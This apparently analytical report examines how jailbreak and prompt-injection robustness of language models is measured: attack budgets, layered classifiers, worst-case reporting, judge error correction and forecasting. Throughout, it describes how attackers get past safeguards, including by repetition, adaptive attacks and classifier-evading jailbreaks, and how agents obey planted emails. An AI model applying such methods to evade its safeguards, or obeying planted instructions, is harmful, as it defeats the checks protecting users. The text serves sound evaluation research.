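Most of the percentages come from tests with weak attackers, who send one message and stop. A tester can repeat this with thousands of prompts and count the harmful answers. UK AISI's experts look for a single technique that works, so they report their result in hours, and OpenAI describes its own long searches mostly in words. A reader who collects only percentages will therefore learn mostly about attackers who give up quickly. The main exception is Anthropic's coding test, in which a trained attacker makes 200 attempts at every scenario.

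Many of the developers' percentages also describe a model with its classifiers off, while the long searches target the complete system. Multiplying the failure rates of the separate layers gives a rate for the whole product only if the layers fail independently. Suppose a model answers 3% of jailbreaks and a classifier misses 3% of them. If the failures are independent, 0.09% of jailbreaks get past both, but if the same prompts defeat both, the figure is 3%. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) treats layered defences as an ensemble of detectors and examines when combining them helps, which depends on what the detectors share. A jailbreak that makes a harmful request look harmless may well fool both the model and the classifier. Testing one layer alone, as SecureBio did with GPT-6.2 Astra, can reveal that the layer has stopped working, but measuring what gets past all the layers requires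 an attack on the whole system.

Attackers' budgets are given in attempts, hours, dollars or chip-hours, and nobody has published a way to convert between them. Dollars come closest to a common unit, but Timm and colleagues' dollar figure leaves out the attacker's own time, which is most of what UK AISI measures.

The clearest effects on releases came from single findings. One reported bypass led to Fable 5 being taken offline, and OpenAI changed GPT-6.2 Astra because of one unexpected result from SecureBio. No published rate has visibly delayed a launch by itself. Some decisions concern who gets a model rather than whether it is released, as with Anthropic's split between Fable and Mythos. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), the US government asked the company in June to start GPT-5.6 with a small group of trusted partners, after it had shown officials its plans and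 the models' capabilities.

### Should attackers count as users?

People who attack a model are among its users. If a developer advertises 99.9% compliance but leaves attackers out, the figure doesn't cover everyone who will use the model. A school that buys the model, for example, will have pupils who spend a lunch break trying to break it.

Leaving attackers out also requires someone to decide which prompts are attacks. A person who rewords a refused question about toxins could be attempting a jailbreak or studying for a class. A developer that sorts prompts after seeing the answers can exclude its most embarrassing failures by labeling those prompts adversarial. OpenAI's estimate of harassment in real ChatGPT conversations avoids this problem because it doesn't separate out attacks, so attackers count in proportion to their traffic.

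A small share of traffic can account for most of the expected harm. Suppose one prompt in 100,000 comes from someone who wants a weapon, and the model helps with 2% of those prompts. It breaks its policy on 0.1% of the others, usually with something like a rude joke. If helping with the weapon is a million times as harmful as the joke, the weapon prompts account for 99.5% of the expected harm.

Supporters of a pooled rate can reply, correctly in principle, that this is a reason to weight failures by harm and that dropping attackers would make matters worse. But if the weapon answer is only a thousand times as harmful as the joke, its share of the expected harm falls from 99.5% to 17%. Nobody can measure that ratio well enough to tell which share is right, so the weighted figure would mostly reflect the judgment of whoever picked the weights.

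The weights would also change from model to model. Jailbreaks can make a model less capable, which limits what an attacker gains, but this loss shrinks as models improve. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on Claude models in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*. The small Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its performance on five benchmarks, while Opus 4.6 at its highest thinking effort lost only 7.7%. Boundary Point Jailbreaking, UK AISI's automated technique, evaded the classifiers almost perfectly with nearly no loss of capability. The same jailbreak success rate therefore implies more risk for a stronger model, even before counting its additional abilities. Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely on this loss of capability in a safety case.

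### An average that moves with the defence

A stronger objection to combining the results is that attackers don't make up a fixed share of traffic. A developer could try to estimate the share from its logs, but it would miss the attackers who pass for ordinary users, and those are the ones it most needs to count.

The share of traffic that comes from attackers also depends on the safeguards. If 100 people each keep trying until they get one harmful answer, and each attempt has a 50% chance of working, they need about 200 attempts in total. If the developer improves the safeguards and the chance falls to 1%, they need about 10,000. Compliance under attack rises from 50% to 99%, but all 100 people still get a harmful answer. If the traffic also includes a million harmless prompts, the attackers' share grows from 0.02% to about 1%, while the pooled violation rate stays at about 0.01%.

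Some real attackers give up, and 10,000 attempts would trigger far more alerts than 200, so the better safeguards would help somewhat. How much they help depends on how many people give up or lose their accounts, which neither rate measures.

Attackers also change their methods over time. In its card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that it updated its multi-turn evaluations to keep up with evolving threats and adversarial behaviour. A change in the score may therefore come from the new prompts rather than the model.

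One argument for including attackers in the average is that crime statistics have all of these faults too. Burglars respond to better locks and many crimes go unreported, but governments still publish a burglary rate every year because a dated, imperfect figure is better than none. This argument works well when the rate describes last month's traffic. It is much weaker for a release decision, because a new model has no traffic yet and one jailbreak posted on launch day could change the figure overnight.

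Maple and colleagues treat baseline safety and resistance to jailbreaks as related but separate properties, which is a simpler argument against pooling them.

### The worst case within a budget

Some testers name an attacker and a budget and report the worst result that attacker achieved, rather than an average. They then don't have to estimate how many attackers there are. This approach also fits how attackers behave because, as Timm and colleagues point out, attackers search for the weakest link, and someone who has found a technique that works every time has no reason to use an average one.

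A developer can choose a convenient budget, just as it could choose a convenient mix of prompts. But readers can compare a budget with what a criminal could plausibly spend, and they have no similar benchmark for the share of adversarial prompts. A developer can also publish results for several budgets, as OpenAI does with its worst-case curve.

A more serious limitation is that a worst case is only the worst that anyone found. OpenAI blocked its own best jailbreak of GPT-5.6, and UK AISI then found others. A worst-case result should therefore come with a description of who searched and for how long, and readers should treat it as a minimum for what an attacker can achieve.

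The method also has to separate harms by severity. If any lapse on any prompt counts as a defeat, nearly every model will fail once the set of prompts is large enough, and the result will depend on the most trivial request in the set. Counting only reliable help with weapons or serious cyberattacks avoids this problem, but it leaves out cases such as a distressed teenager who isn't trying to bypass the model's safeguards. Those cases need a separate failure rate for ordinary use.

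A developer can improve its worst-case result by blocking more requests, as Anthropic did when it widened the safety margin for Fable 5. That result doesn't show how many harmless users are also blocked, so it needs an over-refusal rate beside it.

For severe misuse, the worst case within a budget is the most useful of these measures, because a few determined people could cause most of the harm. The strongest argument for including attackers is that leaving them out would hide them. Reporting a separate figure for them avoids this without requiring anyone to guess their share.

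### When two success rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that attack success rates are comparable if they meet two conditions. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the probabilities the two rates estimate can be meaningfully compared. The second, measurement validity, is that each rate actually measures its probability. Different attack budgets break the first condition, and a biased judge or harmless prompts labeled as harmful break the second.

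Few pairs of rows in the table above could meet the first condition, and even two figures for the same model may not. In a review of Anthropic's June card, Digital Applied (2026) reports that an adaptive attacker with 200 attempts per coding scenario succeeded 0.41% of the time against Fable 5. In the September card, an adaptive attacker with the same number of attempts per scenario succeeded 9.70% of the time, about 24 times as often. Something else in the set-up must have differed, such as the attacker, the scenarios or the safeguards.

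Nguyen and colleagues reversed the ranking of two attacks by deliberately changing the set-up. On Vicuna, a small open-weight model, an attack that repeatedly rewrites a request beat one that uses a science-fiction template by 32 percentage points. The rewriting attack could draw up to 25 responses per request, while the template attack got one. When each could draw at most five, the rewriting attack lost by 50 points. The researchers had also cut the number of separate searches in the rewriting attack from five to one, so the limit on responses may not explain the whole reversal.

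A budget of 100 attempts may also contain far fewer than 100 distinct ones. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) describes a test in which the attacker sent one fixed wording 100 times to a model set to answer as predictably as possible. The attempts differed only because of small irregularities in how the computer grouped its work. The paper recommends dividing the number of distinct responses to each request by the number of attempts. A result near one means that nearly every attempt produced a different response.

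Randomness in a model's answers can make a large difference to an attacker who tries repeatedly while barely changing the success rate of a single try. Chouldechova and colleagues put 100 harmful prompts to Llama 2 chat models under 49 settings, some of which made the answers more varied, and drew 49 responses to each prompt under each setting. The success rate for a single response stayed near 20% except at the highest levels of randomness, but the share of prompts with at least one success in 49 rose much more. Added randomness made many prompts less likely to succeed on a single try, but it also raised many others from almost no chance to a small one, which accumulates over 49 tries.

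Repetition can therefore account for much of a jailbreak's apparent success. On a different set of 160 prompts, Chouldechova and colleagues repeated each plain request 50 times with sampling set to be very random, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The best jailbreak in an earlier study of the same model had scored 88%. The judges weren't identical, so the five-point difference means little, but a jailbreak that gets many tries should be called effective only if it beats plain repetition.

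Testers can correct for a judge's mistakes if they know how often it makes them. Let *s* be the true success rate, *c* the share of real successes that the judge catches, and *f* the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. The expected published rate is

*c* × *s* + *f* × (1 − *s*).

Rearranged, the true rate is

*s* = (published rate − *f*) / (*c* − *f*).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two equally robust systems that appear to fail 46% and 60% of the time. Their figures imply that the judge catches 76% of successful attacks on the first system and wrongly counts 16% of failed attacks as successes. On the second system, those rates are 90% and 30%. The formula gives 50% for both systems.

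The correction requires people to check a sample of answers from every model, because the same judge can make different errors on different models. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) partly addresses this problem. It reports a test of three Claude models on 7,826 harmful requests, in which the same five judge models assessed all three and an attack counted as a success only if at least four judges agreed. This keeps the attacks and judges constant and should remove many isolated errors, but it wouldn't remove a mistake that most of the judges make about one model's style of answering.

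### Forecasting from a small test

Jones and colleagues use each test prompt's chance of producing a bad response to forecast three things about a much larger deployment: the highest such chance among all its prompts, the share of prompts whose chance exceeds a set level, and the probability of at least one bad response if the model answers every prompt once.

Their method takes the ten riskiest prompts in the test and extends the trend. If *Q*(*n*) is the chance of failure on the riskiest of *n* prompts, they assume that

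−log *Q*(*n*) = *C* × *n*^(−*k*),

where *C* and *k* come from the test data. Each tenfold increase in prompts then shrinks the logarithm by the same factor. Say the riskiest of 100 prompts fails once in 100 million tries and the riskiest of 1,000 fails once in 10,000. The number of zeros has halved from eight to four. The method would forecast one failure in 100 tries for the riskiest of 10,000 prompts, and one in ten for the riskiest of 100,000. A developer who tried each of the 1,000 test prompts once would almost certainly have seen no failure at all. (These figures are invented.)

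In tests on requests about dangerous chemicals and biological substances, the forecasts for the riskiest prompt were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. A tenfold error is large for a release decision, but the usual alternative is to report that a test that was too small found no failures.

The method assumes that test prompts and later prompts come from the same population, and Jones and colleagues studied only misusers who don't adapt. They acknowledge that real adversaries may adjust their prompts to the model. The method is therefore better suited to ordinary users, whose past prompts resemble their future ones, than to attackers, because a forecast based on past jailbreaks can't account for new ones.

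Extrapolating success rates to more attempts at the same prompts is also risky. Schaeffer and colleagues found a power law for most of their models, which would let a tester extend a short curve, but *Escaping Alignment* (2026) reports that success rates on several medium-sized open-weight models didn't follow a fixed power law. Even with budgets of around 10,000 attempts, some of the 400 prompts in those experiments hadn't produced a success, and leaving them out made the models look easier to break than they were. A developer who stops at fifteen attempts has many more unresolved prompts and much less data to extrapolate from.

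### Fixed prompts and adaptive attackers

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that stronger adaptive attacks got past defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection that had looked robust in static tests. In response, *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* takes every figure in its own experiments from an attacker who knows the defence, and it identifies the one defence it didn't have the budget to attack adaptively.

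*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tries to measure how much static tests overstate a defence's strength. It takes the most successful attack on each of several defences and averages their success rates. On one small open-weight model, the average was 21.7% for static attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. On another, the gap was 11.5 percentage points.

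The two rates are hard to compare because they cover different sets of cases. The static rate covers 420 cases, but adaptive attacks are resource-intensive, so the adaptive rate covers only 40, all from a subset chosen because it was vulnerable. The static rate on those 40 might also be well above 21.7%. Running both kinds of attack on the same cases would show how much of the gap comes from adapting.

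Fixed prompt sets are still useful because they take few resources to run, testers can give every model the same prompts, and a model that fails is vulnerable to attacks that anyone can copy.

### Two models and two winners

A hypothetical example shows how the number of attempts can reverse the ranking of two models. Each model faces 100 scenarios, and all attempts are independent. An attempt against model A has a 1% chance of success in every scenario. An attempt against model B has a 40% chance in ten scenarios and a 0.01% chance in the other 90. The table gives the average number of scenarios broken at several attempt limits that testers use.

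| Attempts per scenario | A test with this budget | Broken, model A | Broken, model B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | CAISI's test of DeepSeek | 1.0 | 4.0 | A |
| 10 | Anthropic's web browser test | 9.6 | 10.0 | A |
| 15 | Gray Swan's benchmark | 14.0 | 10.1 | B |
| 200 | Anthropic's coding test | 86.6 | 11.8 | B |

Model A performs better up to the tenth attempt and model B from the eleventh. Any practice that averages over single attempts, including OpenAI's average for prompt injection and SpaceXAI's jailbreak rates, favours A. Both models would pass under xAI's old limit of one in twenty. OpenAI's worst-case curves for the two models would cross, and readers would have to decide which part of the graph mattered to them.

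B would probably do better in a search for a universal jailbreak. An attacker who repeats each request 200 times succeeds against A in 87% of scenarios, which is above the 75% mark in FAR.AI's test if repetition counts as a technique. The same method succeeds against B in 12% of scenarios, and the attacker needs a new idea for the rest.

If officials act on a single reported bypass, as they did with Fable 5, they are more likely to act against B. Someone who tries one of B's weak scenarios three times has a 78% chance of finding a bypass to report, compared with 3% for any scenario on A. B is also easier to fix than A, which has no particular weakness to close. Closing B's ten weak scenarios would cut the attacker's success rate per attempt from 4% to about 0.01%.

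The EU code would let the provider choose the attack scenario. If a criminal sends one planted email to each of a thousand agents, about 10 would obey if they all ran on model A, and about 40 if they all ran on model B. If a spy makes 200 attempts on one company's agent, the chance of success is 87% with A and 12% with B. A provider could therefore justify releasing either model by choosing the scenario in which that model does better.

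Model A's result might come entirely from the judge's errors. If a judge wrongly counts 1% of safe answers as successful attacks, and its errors are independent, a model that never fails would also appear to fail in 1% of attempts and in 87 out of 100 scenarios. To find out, somebody would have to read the answers that the judge counted as successful attacks.
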